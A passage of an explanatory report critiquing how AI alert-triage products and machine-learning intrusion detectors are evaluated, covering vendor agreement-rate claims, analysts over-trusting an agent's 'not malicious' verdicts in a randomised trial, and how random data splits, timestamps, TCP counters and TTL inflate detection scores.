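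Other surveys had similar results. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a Dropzone AI survey in which 55% of alerts were never investigated and only 2% of organisations investigated all of theirs. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга* ("The AI investigator in the monitoring centre"), cites a Vectra AI survey of 1,450 practitioners, who reported an average of nearly 3,000 alerts a day, with 63% unhandled. Crogl, which sponsored the survey that TechSpective describes, and Dropzone AI both sell AI for security operations, and Vectra AI sells detection tools. The answers are also respondents' estimates, not counts from logs. Still, many SOCs very likely leave a large share of their alerts unread.

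False alarms can also lower recall in practice, because people stop responding to alerts. In 2000 Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security and turned to studies of operators in power stations and paper mills. Axelsson interpreted these studies as showing that most operators lose faith in an alarm system well before half its alarms are false.

A triage model's queue contains a higher share of attacks than raw traffic does, because detection rules have already removed most normal activity. That share varies widely. Of the 1,247 alerts that Tsegai and colleagues assembled, 225 (18%) belonged to attacks. In The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), a security vendor sorted about 73,000 alerts set off by AI tools and found that 0.02%, around fifteen alerts, were real attacks. Another 5.8% were genuine risks, such as a coding agent running with its safeguards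 switched off, and the rest were noise.

On that last queue, a model with 98% recall and a 2% false positive rate would have a precision of 1% if only real attacks count as positives, and 75% if the risks count too. A triage score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the vendor counted as a positive and how common positives were.

### CrowdStrike's 98%

In February 2025 CrowdStrike announced Charlotte AI Detection Triage, which labels alerts from the company's endpoint software as true or false positives and recommends what to do next. In the press release, CrowdStrike reports accuracy of over 98%, which it defines in a footnote as the share of decisions that match those of Falcon Complete, its managed security team. The company uses the more exact term "agreement rate" in a blog post from the same day, but "+98% accuracy" in its data sheet.

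The comparison thus treats the verdicts of CrowdStrike's analysts as the truth. Neither the press release nor the blog post gives the number of alerts compared, how many were real attacks, or how many of those attacks Charlotte dismissed. CrowdStrike trained the system on millions of triage decisions by the same team, so the figure measures how closely the system matches the analysts it learned from, which has some value if the analysts are good but is different from accuracy.

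CrowdStrike calculated the other headline figure, more than 40 hours of work saved per week, by multiplying the average number of alerts that Charlotte triages by the assumed five minutes per alert. Forty hours corresponds to 480 alerts a week. With 98% agreement, Charlotte and the analysts would disagree on about ten of those. The 98% figure doesn't distinguish between needless escalations, which would be a minor nuisance, and dismissed attacks, which would make the product dangerous.

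How bad it could be depends on prevalence. Let d be the share of alerts on which the model and the analysts disagree. In the worst case every disagreement is a missed attack, and then

recall = 1 − d / p

With d = 2%, recall is at least 90% if one alert in five is an attack, but could be as low as 60% if one in twenty is. If only 2% of alerts are attacks, recall could be zero, because a program that closes every alert would also agree with the analysts 98% of the time. That program would score 0 on Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement two raters would reach by chance. This is no reason to think Charlotte closes every alert, but a customer can't work out its recall from an agreement rate.

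### When the analysts are wrong

Agreement scores also count the analysts' mistakes as correct answers. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for incident response agents, cites operational data suggesting that tier 2 analysts under time pressure recognise 85–90% of real attacks and correctly dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. If analysts dismiss 12 of 100 real attacks, a model that copies their decisions scores 100% agreement on those attacks, while a model that catches all 100 scores 88%.

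*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a working SOC where analysts used an AI companion that drafted a verdict for each ticket. The companion and the analyst disagreed outright on seven tickets, and each time the companion's draft was "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Only one of the seven was clearly the companion's error. In that case, a rule had fired because a Windows machine contacted a harmless IP lookup service that some password-stealing malware also uses. The alert linked to a sample of such malware as background reading, and the companion treated the sample as evidence about the machine.

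In other tickets, the network had already blocked the traffic, so the analysts closed them as benign, by which they meant that nothing remained to be done. Someone may still have attempted an attack. A score based on agreement with the analysts would count all seven tickets against the companion.

### What Microsoft has published

Microsoft has released far more detail than CrowdStrike. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas, Gharib and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that recommends a grade for each incident, or group of related alerts. The grade can be true positive, false positive, or benign positive, which covers informational findings. The product is part of a suite built around language models, but the triage model is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

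The customers' own analysts supplied the correct grades. Across twelve regions the model's average macro F1 was 0.87. For one region the paper includes the full confusion matrix:

| Analysts' grade | Model: true positive | Model: benign positive | Model: false positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 929 | 170 | 50 | 1,149 |
| Benign positive | 62 | 4,748 | 45 | 4,855 |
| False positive | 66 | 221 | 2,869 | 3,156 |

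Freitas, Gharib and colleagues say the model rarely grades a true positive as benign or false, and put the rate at 2.4%. That is 220 such errors divided by all 9,160 incidents. The model was 93% accurate, but it graded 19% of the 1,149 true positives as benign or false.

Several things soften this. The model put 170 of the 220 misses in the benign positive class, which the paper acknowledges SOCs define inconsistently. The matrix also describes the model at the setting that gave the best macro F1. In the product, Microsoft shows a recommendation only when the model is confident enough to be right about 90% of the time, which limits recommendations to 41% of incidents, and an analyst makes the decision. But customers don't grade every kind of incident, so the model's performance on ungraded kinds is unknown. The 19% can be calculated only because Microsoft published the matrix, and no comparable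 calculation is possible for Charlotte.

Two of the same researchers have since described an LLM agent, the Dynamic Threat Detection Agent. Freitas and Gharib (2026), in *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot*, explain that it examines existing incidents for malicious activity that the original alerts did not cover. It builds a timeline of related events, forms hypotheses, looks for evidence for and against each one, and issues an alert of its own if it finds something new. Over 120 days, customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of these alerts, and 80.1% were true positives. Security Point Break's *Microsoft Reveals Production Metrics for Defender's AI Hunter* (2026) lists the counts behind that average:

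| Phase of attack | True positives | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 86 | 32 | 72.9% |
| Execution | 159 | 38 | 80.7% |
| After compromise | 626 | 147 | 81.0% |

This is better evidence than a laboratory score. It comes from customers' networks, where attacks occur at their actual rate, so it needs no correction of the kind Axelsson described. But the agent has an easier job than a flow classifier, since it only looks at incidents that Microsoft's software has already prioritized.

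The grades may not be typical, however. The agent raised a new alert in about 15% of the incidents it investigated, and the cost figures cover some 90,000 incidents. If those incidents are representative, the agent raised more than 13,000 alerts, and customers graded about one in twelve.

Customer grades also can't measure recall, because nobody grades an alert that the agent failed to raise. Freitas and Gharib tested this separately in an offline evaluation on hidden malicious activity. The agent's F1 was 0.78 with GPT-5.4 and 0.66 with GPT-4.1. According to Security Point Break, the 120-day sample came from the agent running on GPT-4.1.

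A third Microsoft claim concerns its managed service, Defender Experts. Goel (2025), in *How Microsoft Defender Experts uses AI to cut through the noise*, writes that software sorts out half of the service's noise "with 100% precision". The system compares each new incident with hundreds of thousands of past investigations and grades it by similarity. Noise is the positive class here, so precision means the share of incidents labelled as noise that really were noise. This is a sensible measure when the danger is closing a real attack as noise.

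High accuracy in labeling incidents as noise is easy to get when attacks are rare. If one incident in 5,000 is an attack, a program that labels incidents as noise at random will have 99.98% of those labels right. Axelsson similarly observed that when a detector raises no alarm, it is nearly always correct, even if the detector is poor. Goel doesn't report how many incidents there were or how many were attacks. If 1,000 incidents were closed with no known errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

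Defender Experts analysts review the incidents that the system labels as noise. Goel presents this as a guard against missed threats, but seeing the label can change how people judge an incident, which weakens the review.

| Claim | What the company counted | Whose verdict was the truth | Real attacks in the count | Missed attacks reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotte AI, over 98% accuracy (CrowdStrike) | Triage decisions that match | CrowdStrike's analysts | Not given | No |
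| Guided response, macro F1 0.87 (Freitas, Gharib and colleagues) | Graded incidents | Customers' analysts | 1,149 in the one published matrix | Yes, 220 |
| Threat detection agent, 80.1% precision (Freitas and Gharib) | Alerts that customers graded | Customers | 871 | Only in an offline test |
| Defender Experts, 100% precision on noise (Goel) | Incidents labelled as noise | Not specified; Microsoft's analysts review them | Not given | No count |

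### Analysts who see a model's verdict

Antipov's article opens with the claim that analysts who saw a neural network's "safe" verdict missed three times as many attacks as analysts who worked without it. The source is almost certainly a randomised trial at Microsoft, which Bono (2025) describes in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. The trial's figures are 46% with the verdict and 17% without it, a factor of 2.7.

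Bono recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft and gave each of them 25 emails to classify as malicious or not. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Experts had examined all 93 and found 11 malicious. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- 52 analysts, the control group, saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
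- 56 saw the emails sorted by the agent's verdict, along with the verdict and a short explanation.
- 59 saw the sorted emails but did not know that an agent had sorted them.

The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono introduced errors to test the analysts' vigilance. Ten malicious emails got a false "not malicious" verdict, with an explanation taken from a similar harmless email, and five harmless emails got a false "malicious" verdict. Each analyst's queue contained one email with each kind of false verdict. The analysts who saw verdicts also learned that "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and "not malicious" verdicts about 95%.

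| Email and verdict | What the analyst did | Saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct verdict | Flagged it (right) | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correct verdict | Dismissed it (right) | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, false "malicious" verdict | Flagged it (wrong) | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, false "not malicious" verdict | Dismissed it (wrong) | 46% | 17% |

The claim of "three times as many" comes from the last row. Each analyst judged one such email, so the percentages correspond to about 26 of 56 analysts in one group and 9 of 52 in the other. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but its size is uncertain. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 1.4 to 5.2.

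The agent's "malicious" verdicts made little difference to the analysts, whether correct or false. Bono concludes that the analysts did not rubber-stamp these verdicts, and the seven tickets in the working SOC are consistent with that. "Not malicious" verdicts had much more influence, and they helped more often than they hurt because they stopped analysts from flagging harmless emails.

Deferring to the verdict was reasonable given the rules of the trial. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for a harmless email, plus a reward for speed. An analyst whose only information is a verdict that is right 95% of the time should agree with it. Real SOCs create much the same incentive when they ask people to confirm hundreds of dismissals a day. Analysts who review incidents already labelled as noise, as at Defender Experts, are therefore a weaker check than analysts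 who judge the incidents before seeing the label.

### What assistance improves

The same trial is also the best evidence in these sources that assistance works. When analysts read only the emails the agent flagged, they found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, and their F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.93. These results depend on the agent making no mistakes.

In Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples, the agent's precision and recall were near 80%. Bono estimates that with an agent of that quality, analysts would find five times as many malicious emails per minute, with an F1 of 0.77. If 20% of emails are malicious instead of 12%, the gain in speed falls to a factor of three. Recall was 0.70 with the agent and 0.79 in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant once Bono adjusted for experience. Around four-fifths of the gain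 in speed came from not having to read the emails the agent had dismissed, and the rest came from its verdicts and explanations.

Other studies report smaller improvements. Microsoft's *The AI-powered CISO* summarises earlier randomised trials in which security staff with AI assistance were 7% more accurate and 22% faster. Cloud Security Alliance's *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy, Speed, and Consistency* compares analysts with and without Dropzone AI's investigation software on two alerts, one about cloud storage and one about failed logins. Both alerts had already been escalated for investigation, so the study could not show whether assistance leads people to dismiss attacks.

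Liu, Bharadwaja and Kumar (2025) report in *Charting the Future of SOC* that agents now work on 75% of the phishing and malware incidents in Defender Experts' queue, and that the service resolves incidents nearly 72% faster. They give no precision or recall figures. They describe a useful step before release, in which agents investigate alongside human analysts. If the analysts can't see the agents' verdicts, comparing the two sets of verdicts avoids the problem Bono found.

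A stronger argument for automated triage is that, without it, alerts often go unread. If a team reads 37% of its alerts, chosen at random, and recognises 87% of the attacks among them, it catches about a third of all attacks. An agent with 80% recall that reads every alert would catch far more. In practice, teams start with the alerts that look most serious, so the true gap is smaller, and none of these surveys measured it.

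The Phishing Triage Agent closes emails it judges harmless without human review, and Bono recommends keeping it that way. The trial's figures allow a rough check. Of 1,000 reported emails, 120 would be malicious, and an agent with 80% precision and recall would close 880 emails, 24 of them malicious. Analysts who reviewed those 880 with the agent's verdicts in view would catch about 13 of the 24 and wrongly flag about 120 harmless emails. At 1.8 minutes per email, the review would take 26 hours. (The paper gives its times in seconds, but two seconds is too short to open a folder of evidence and judge an email, so the unit is probably minutes.) That is about two hours of work per phishing email caught, which is a lot, so Bono's recommendation is defensible for reported emails.

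It is harder to defend for other alerts, where a miss may do much more harm. Microsoft's documentation now calls the product the Security Alert Triage Agent and lists previews for cloud and identity alerts, including possible web shells and accounts taken over after password guessing. The agent also resolves these alerts when it classifies them as false. Microsoft cites the improvements the phishing agent showed in controlled evaluations, but Bono's trial tested only emails.

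## How data splits and recording artefacts inflate detection scores

The precision calculations for rare attacks take a classifier's recall and false positive rate as given. For flow classifiers, both figures usually come from a test set that researchers drew at random from the same recordings as the training set. Testing this way can make a model look far better than it is.

### One attack run on both sides of the split

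Suppose an attacker points a password-guessing program at a server's remote-login port and tries 10,000 passwords. Each attempt opens a connection, fails and closes it, which leaves 10,000 almost identical flows. Three of them might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Flow | Port | Packets | Bytes | Duration | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 4,117 | 22 | 21 | 4,312 | 1.92 s | training |
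| Attempt 4,118 | 22 | 21 | 4,312 | 1.94 s | test |
| Attempt 4,119 | 22 | 21 | 4,328 | 1.92 s | training |

A random 80/20 split puts about 8,000 of these flows in the training set and 2,000 in the test set. A model that only copies the label of the most similar training flow will label all 2,000 correctly. It can evidently recognise this run, but a SOC needs it to recognise the next one, which may come from a different program and hit a server that answers differently. Short runs have the same problem. For a test flow from a run of ten, the chance that none of the other nine flows is in the training set is 0.2⁹, about one in two million.

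This is a form of leakage, meaning that the training data contains information that gives away test answers and would be absent in real use. It also makes the usual margin of error too narrow. For 2,000 independent test items, the statistical bound for held-out data gives a margin of 3 points. But the 2,000 flows count as only one trial when estimating accuracy on new password-guessing runs, and for one trial the same formula gives a margin of more than 100 points.

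A campaign-held-out split avoids this by keeping all traffic from a given attack run out of training. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) surveyed 89 public datasets in *Network Intrusion Datasets* and found that many have no fixed division into training and test data, so researchers often have to construct their own. A random split of the 5G mobile network data used in *Cross-Layer Intrusion Detection in 5G O-RAN* (2026) puts traffic from 41 of the 42 recorded runs in both the training and test sets.

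### Testing on whole attack runs

Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, measured the effect on four public flow datasets. UNSW-NB15 has 2.5 million flows. CIC-IDS2017 (2.8 million) and CIC-IDS2018 (16 million) record similar attacks on different laboratory networks. CNS-IDS2017 is a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 that another team published in 2022. It fixes mislabelled flows and errors in how the original software divided traffic into flows.

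Campos first used the common random 70/30 split on CIC-IDS2017, and a random forest distinguished attacks from normal traffic with an F1 of 0.997, the same figure as in an earlier paper. Campos then trained on all attack runs but one, tested on the remaining run, and repeated this for each run in turn. The datasets don't label runs, so Campos sometimes treated a day of recording as a run. This stricter test used random forests and XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it.

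| Dataset | Best F1, attack or normal | Precision | Recall | Best macro recall, naming the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.596 | 0.801 | 0.474 | 42.3% |
| CNS-IDS2017 (corrected) | 0.949 | 0.989 | 0.912 | 65.5% |
| CIC-IDS2018 | 0.767 | 0.870 | 0.686 | 57.3% |

On CIC-IDS2017 the best F1 fell from 0.997 to 0.596, and the model missed more than half of the attack flows.

Leakage does not account for all of the fall. For the stricter test, Campos also tuned the models and thinned out the normal traffic in training. Some held-out runs were a harder test than a new run of a known attack would be. Because the dataset has few repeated runs, Campos merged password guessing against SSH (remote login) and FTP (file transfer) into one class, so a model tested on one had trained only on the other. The model that classified attacks by type recognised 0.5% of these password-guessing flows.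 The denial-of-service attacks pose the same problem because they came from five different tools.

On UNSW-NB15, the random forest reached a macro recall of 99.3% at telling attacks from normal traffic, even on held-out runs, but only 38.2% at naming the attack. Each attack type in that dataset occurs in all four groups of recordings, so the model always had another run of the same attack type to learn from. This probably explains part of the high detection recall.

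The score of 0.767 on CIC-IDS2018 is only slightly above the F1 of 0.73 that a program would get by flagging every flow as an attack. That baseline is high because Campos kept only 2 million of the dataset's 13.5 million normal flows, which left attacks at 58% of the total.

### What the corrected dataset implies

On the corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, the best F1 on held-out attack runs is 0.949, which recovers 0.35 of the 0.40 lost on the original data. If shared attack runs had caused the whole fall, the corrected version should show a similar one. Faults in the original dataset therefore seem to matter more than any inability of the models to recognise new runs.

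A random split can hide such faults because they tend to repeat within a run. If the software mislabels one kind of flow in a password-guessing run, it may mislabel hundreds of them. The model then learns the wrong label from the flows in the training set and is scored as correct when it repeats that label on the flows in the test set. In a held-out run the errors may follow a different pattern, and the model loses points for not reproducing them. Campos did not test this explanation, but it fits both results.

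The recovery may also have happened because Campos kept only successful attacks in the corrected data, and failed attempts are presumably harder to tell from normal traffic. Campos gives no random-split score for the corrected data, but a random split could have raised F1 by at most 0.051, since F1 cannot exceed 1.

The 0.596 score therefore very likely understates what a flow classifier can do with sound data. But even the best model on the corrected data would be a problem for a SOC. The table and the class sizes imply that it wrongly flags about 0.3% of normal flows. If one flow in 1,000 is an attack, only about 22% of its alerts would be real attacks.

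### Training on one network and testing on the other

Campos also trained models on the 2017 data and tested them on the 2018 data, and vice versa, using the features the two datasets share. The last column below can be calculated from the other figures and the class sizes.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2017 | 2018 | 0.897 | 0.683 | 0.776 | 11% |
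| XGBoost | 2017 | 2018 | 0.996 | 0.235 | 0.381 | 0.1% |
| Random forest | 2018 | 2017 | 0.538 | 0.401 | 0.459 | 8% |
| XGBoost | 2018 | 2017 | 0.256 | 0.295 | 0.274 | 21% |

Campos notes that precision is much worse after training on the 2018 data, and treats this as a sign of poor transfer. For the random forest, most of the difference comes from the share of attacks in the test data, which is 58% for 2018 and only 20% for 2017. The model wrongly flagged a similar share of normal flows whichever year it was trained on. If attacks had made up 58% of both test sets, its precision would have been 0.90 and 0.87.

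Recall did fall, with XGBoost finding less than a third of the attack flows in either direction and the random forest finding 40% of those in the 2017 data. But the random forest trained on 2017 did as well on the 2018 data (0.776) as the best model trained on other runs from 2018 (0.767), so a different laboratory network was no harder for it than an unfamiliar run on the same network.

When the models had to name the attack, XGBoost trained on the 2018 data and tested on the 2017 data had an F1 of 0.813 but a macro recall of 28.6%. A reader who saw only the F1 would think the model had transferred well.

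### Recordings that give the attack away

Models trained on CIC-IDS2018 had surprisingly high recall on cross-site scripting, an attack that hides hostile code in a web page. Flow records contain no page content, so Campos suspects that the models learned some quirk of timing or size in how the dataset's creators staged the attack.

In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) looked for such quirks in CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, a dataset of 126 recordings that cover seven kinds of attack. Attacks make up 20.5% of its 3.6 million flows. One kind is ARP spoofing, in which an attacker on the local network poses as another machine to intercept its traffic. Of the 680,865 attack flows of the other six kinds, 99.5% came from a single machine. The dataset's creators also recorded the kinds at different times, with no overlap, so the date alone is almost enough to identify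 the kind of attack.

Roy and Minu trained four models on four sets of features: LightGBM (another method that builds trees in sequence), a random forest, a small neural network and a linear classifier. In the main test they kept whole recordings out of training. For LightGBM they also ran a random split, with these results in per cent:

| Features | Macro F1, held-out recordings | Macro F1, random split | Attack recall, held-out recordings | Attack recall, random split |
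|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 88.4 | 88.0 | 80.6 | 93.5 |
| Without machine addresses | 88.1 | 88.0 | 79.7 | 93.7 |
| Traffic behaviour only | 92.6 | 88.7 | 89.3 | 94.5 |
| Behaviour plus timestamps | 99.3 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.4 |

Adding timestamps raised LightGBM's macro F1 from 92.6% to 99.3% even on recordings held out of training, because all recordings of one kind of attack come from the same period. Its recall on ARP spoofing rose from 36% to 99.5%, but this gain would not carry over to a live network, where those dates are in the past. The random forest gained less, the linear classifier gained nothing, and the neural network's macro F1 fell to 84%.

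Removing the machine addresses had almost no effect on the overall score, even though the attacks were concentrated on one machine. But addresses may matter for attacks that are hard to detect. In DNS beaconing, malware contacts its controller through ordinary-looking domain lookups. Three of the models found 28% of this beaconing when they had all the features, but no model found any from traffic behaviour alone. Roy and Minu conclude that the models had memorised the attacker's address.

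Random splitting raised attack recall by up to 14 points. Roy and Minu attribute this to flows from the same recording appearing in both the training and test sets. Macro F1 did not rise, because the models also produced more false alarms. The recall figures are also hard to compare, since a random test set contains every kind of attack in its usual proportion, while a few held-out recordings can contain a very different mix.

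For traffic behaviour alone, applying LightGBM's recall on each kind of attack in the held-out test to the full dataset's mix of attacks gives an overall recall of 94.4%, almost exactly the random split's result. The five-point rise on those features therefore seems to reflect a change in the mix of attacks, with little or no contribution from leakage. Roy and Minu don't give the recalls needed to repeat the check for the 14-point rise. The smaller differences in the table mean little, because there were only three random seeds and most of the macro F1 scores have standard deviations of 6 to 8 points.

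### What carries over to language models

Campos tested tree-based and linear models, and Roy and Minu tested those and a small neural network. Neither study tested a language model. Their main finding still applies to language models, because the leak is in the data. Any model that can memorise can easily classify a test flow if the training data contains a near-identical one, and any model given a date that reveals the attack can use it. The size of the drop in scores can't be assumed to be the same for language models, because they may read raw packet bytes that flow records leave out, including some that identify the connection.

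Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, tested five published models pre-trained on network traffic, much as BERT is pre-trained on text, and one of their own, Pcap-Encoder. They used collections of encrypted traffic, and three of the six tasks were to identify the application or website that produced it. In the hardest, the model had to identify which of 120 websites a single packet came from.

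Earlier teams had split such data packet by packet, so that packets from one connection could land on both sides. Zhao and colleagues compared this with a split that keeps each connection whole. The accuracies are for models whose pre-trained parts could also change during fine-tuning:

| Model | Split by packet | Split by connection |
|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4% | 28.0% |
| YaTC | 98.2% | 36.6% |
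| NetMamba | 97.4% | 40.7% |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0% | 43.7% |
| netFound | 71.0% | 39.9% |
| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6% | 77.3% |

Packet headers give a model a shortcut. Each TCP connection starts its sequence and acknowledgment counters at random values, and later packets in the connection have values close by, so the two numbers together almost identify the connection. A model that has seen some of a connection's packets in training can match a test packet to them and copy the label.

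Zhao and colleagues confirmed this on ET-BERT. When they randomised the counters and TCP timestamps in the test packets only, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 19.5%. When they randomised them in the training packets too, accuracy was 52.2%, so the model could also use other clues. They also replaced ET-BERT's pre-trained weights with random ones before fine-tuning on the leaky split, and accuracy was still 97.1%, so pre-training had contributed almost nothing to the score on that split.

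Some of the drop in the table occurred because Zhao and colleagues also cut every class in the training set down to the size of the smallest for the stricter split. Scores rose when they kept the original proportions in a related test on whole connections. Models given several packets at once also did better, and netFound reached 90.8% on the 120 websites with connections kept whole.

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, varied the number of packets used from each connection. With one packet per connection, a random split gave nearly the same score as a split that kept each connection whole. With all packets, the random split scored up to 17.8 points higher. The password-guessing example has the same problem, with flows instead of packets.

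### Does better pre-training help?

Zhao and colleagues also found that tree-based models using hand-picked header fields beat all the pre-trained models at identifying websites from single packets. But the tree-based models relied heavily on IP addresses, and without those addresses the best one's macro F1 fell from 82% to about 41%.

In *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) hid addresses and ports from every model in their main comparisons and kept each connection whole. Under these conditions, their own pre-trained model, AlignTraffic, beat simple classifiers by 6 to 31 points of macro F1 on four tasks. When they changed ET-BERT to read one byte at a time instead of overlapping pairs of bytes, its macro F1 on the 120 websites rose from 60% to 86%. Pre-training can therefore help when the input suits it, and the earlier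 models' poor results are partly due to their design.

The useful information is mostly in the unencrypted start of a connection. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the contents of the first packet, AlignTraffic's accuracy fell from 90% to 61%. Shuffling the next four packets lowered it by about one point. Models can also rely heavily on identifiers. Leaving addresses and ports in the data raised ET-BERT's macro F1 from 60% to 85%.

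### Choosing what to hold out

These results don't show how well such models find attacks, because identifying a website is a different task. Zhao and colleagues did include one security task, telling malware from ordinary applications in a dataset called USTC-TFC. ET-BERT scored 100% on it even with connections kept whole, but that may reflect the dataset more than the model. Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, point out that the dataset's creators produced the ordinary traffic with a simulation appliance and took the malware traffic from real networks, so a model could learn to recognise the appliance.

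Yu and colleagues used a stricter split on the same dataset. They kept all connections opened by the same machine on one side of the split, so the models were tested on new machines. YaTC's macro F1 fell from 99.1% to 75.2% and NetMamba's from 98.7% to 75.4%. A simple linear classifier fell from 97.8% to 74.1%, which leaves the pre-trained models with an advantage of about one percentage point.

Keeping connections whole is not always enough, and no single splitting rule works for every dataset. Sharma and colleagues trained a small neural network to identify types of application in two datasets. In the first, where each recording contains a single application, macro F1 fell from 0.992 with a random split to 0.567 when they held out whole recordings. In the second, from a national research network, the score stayed at 0.78 when they held out days or client machines but fell to 0.59 when they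 held out servers.

They propose a quick test to find the weak point before any real training, which is to fit a decision tree on a single identifier, such as the recording's name. In the single-application dataset, that name gave a macro F1 of 0.983 under a random split and exactly zero when they held out whole recordings. Their comparison has the same flaw as Campos's, because some applications have only one or two recordings, and holding one out can remove the application from training.

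Galal found a similar pattern after rebuilding Edge-IIoTset from its raw recordings to remove the misspelt zeros. With a random split, a random forest had a macro recall of 99.9% at telling attacks from normal traffic. When Galal held out the normal traffic of one device at a time, macro recall was slightly higher on three of the four sensors and 91% on the fourth. On the one industrial controller, which uses a different protocol, it fell to 51%, about the same as guessing.

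SecurityBERT's 98.2% accuracy comes from a random split of the original version of that dataset, which has one recording for each of the fourteen attacks. Holding out the ransomware recording would leave no ransomware to train on. Unless a recording contains several separate runs, nobody can repeat the fifteen-way test with whole campaigns held out, and measuring SecurityBERT's recall on a new ransomware run would require new recordings.

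## How flow classifiers perform on other networks, later attacks and altered traffic

Even a campaign-held-out split tests a classifier on the network that supplied its training data. A SOC runs the classifier on its own network, months later, against people who want it to fail. Any difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use is a distribution shift, and the guarantee behind a held-out score does not cover it. Under such a shift, the bound on the true error needs another term:

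error in use ≤ test error + √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ) + d

Here d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of labelled flows. A larger test set shrinks the middle term but not d. Estimating d requires labelled traffic from the network where the model will run, which few SOCs have.

On a new network, both the normal traffic and the attacks differ. Its machines run different software, so a packet size that indicated an attack in the laboratory may be routine there, and both recall and the false positive rate can get worse. New attack types mainly threaten recall, because the model has no examples of them. The bound is least reliable for traffic that an attacker shapes to avoid detection, because the attacker chooses flows that the model gets wrong, so they are not a random sample.

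### The same models on a second network

Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, an encoder model similar to BERT, on a second network and on altered traffic. They used versions of UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2018 that another team had made by converting the raw recordings to NetFlow, a common format for flow records. Both versions have the same 43 features, so a model trained on one can be tested on the other. The two sets share almost no attack types, so the test covered only whether the models could tell attacks from normal traffic.

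Atif and Ali drew 50,000 attack flows and 50,000 normal flows from each dataset. They gave XGBoost the features as numbers. For RoBERTa, they wrote each flow as a line of text listing each feature's name and value, and fine-tuned less than 1% of the model's parameters.

When the training and test flows came from the same dataset, the two models performed almost equally well. XGBoost had an F1 of 0.997 on UNSW-NB15 and 0.978 on CIC-IDS2018, and RoBERTa had 0.994 and 0.975. The next table gives their scores when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on CIC-IDS2018. The last column gives the scores of a program that flags every flow.

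| | XGBoost | RoBERTa | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.812 | 0.658 | 0.667 |
| Precision | 0.760 | 0.529 | 0.500 |
| Recall | 0.871 | 0.871 | 1.000 |
| False positive rate | 0.275 | 0.776 | 1.000 |
| Macro recall | 0.798 | 0.548 | 0.500 |

XGBoost's F1 is 15 points higher than RoBERTa's. The two models found the same share of attacks, but RoBERTa also flagged 38,780 of the 50,000 normal flows. Its F1 of 0.658 is slightly below what a model would score by flagging every flow.

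XGBoost's result is better, but its false positive rate of 27.5% means 275,000 false alarms for every million normal flows, too many for any SOC to handle.

In the other direction, from CIC-IDS2018 to UNSW-NB15, XGBoost found only 3.9% of the attacks and RoBERTa 3.2%, so their F1 scores were just 0.073 and 0.060. Atif and Ali suggest that the models learned to associate attacks with high volume because the 2018 attacks are mostly floods and password guessing, while many UNSW-NB15 attacks are low-volume probes and exploits. They did not record recall for each attack type, so this remains a guess. Campos also found large losses of recall between two laboratory networks, even though the same institute had built both.

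One possible remedy is to train on several networks at once. *BERTector* (2025) fine-tuned a BERT model on a mixture of datasets. The model reached 98.9% accuracy on KDD99, 96.1% on UNSW-NB15 and 99.9% on X-IIoTID, far above models trained on a single dataset. The mixture seems to have included the datasets used for testing. If so, the result shows that one model can learn several networks, which is easier than classifying traffic from a network it has never seen.

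### Removing features that identify the laboratory

XGBoost's F1 of 0.812 on the second network depended on which features Atif and Ali gave it. They first suspected a problem with time-to-live (TTL), a counter in every packet. The sender's operating system sets it to a fixed value, often 64 or 128, and each router on the way lowers it by one. In UNSW-NB15, different machines produced the attacks and the normal traffic, so the TTL can reveal which machine sent a flow and therefore whether the flow is labeled an attack.

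To find other such features, Atif and Ali tested how well a single threshold on each feature could separate attacks from normal flows. They treated a feature as suspect if this gave an F1 above 0.90. They then removed the suspect features in three stages and retrained XGBoost on UNSW-NB15 each time.

| Features removed | Features left | F1 on UNSW-NB15 | F1 on CIC-IDS2018 | Attacks missed on CIC-IDS2018 |
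|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTL | 36 | 0.997 | 0.049 | 96.6% |
| TTL and packet lengths | 32 | 0.997 | 0.028 | 98.5% |
| TTL, packet lengths, TCP flags and window sizes | 29 | 0.997 | 0.812 | 12.9% |

The score on the original network hardly changed, while the score on the other network rose from useless to fair. Testing a model on the same network it was trained on therefore cannot show whether it recognises attacks or laboratory equipment.

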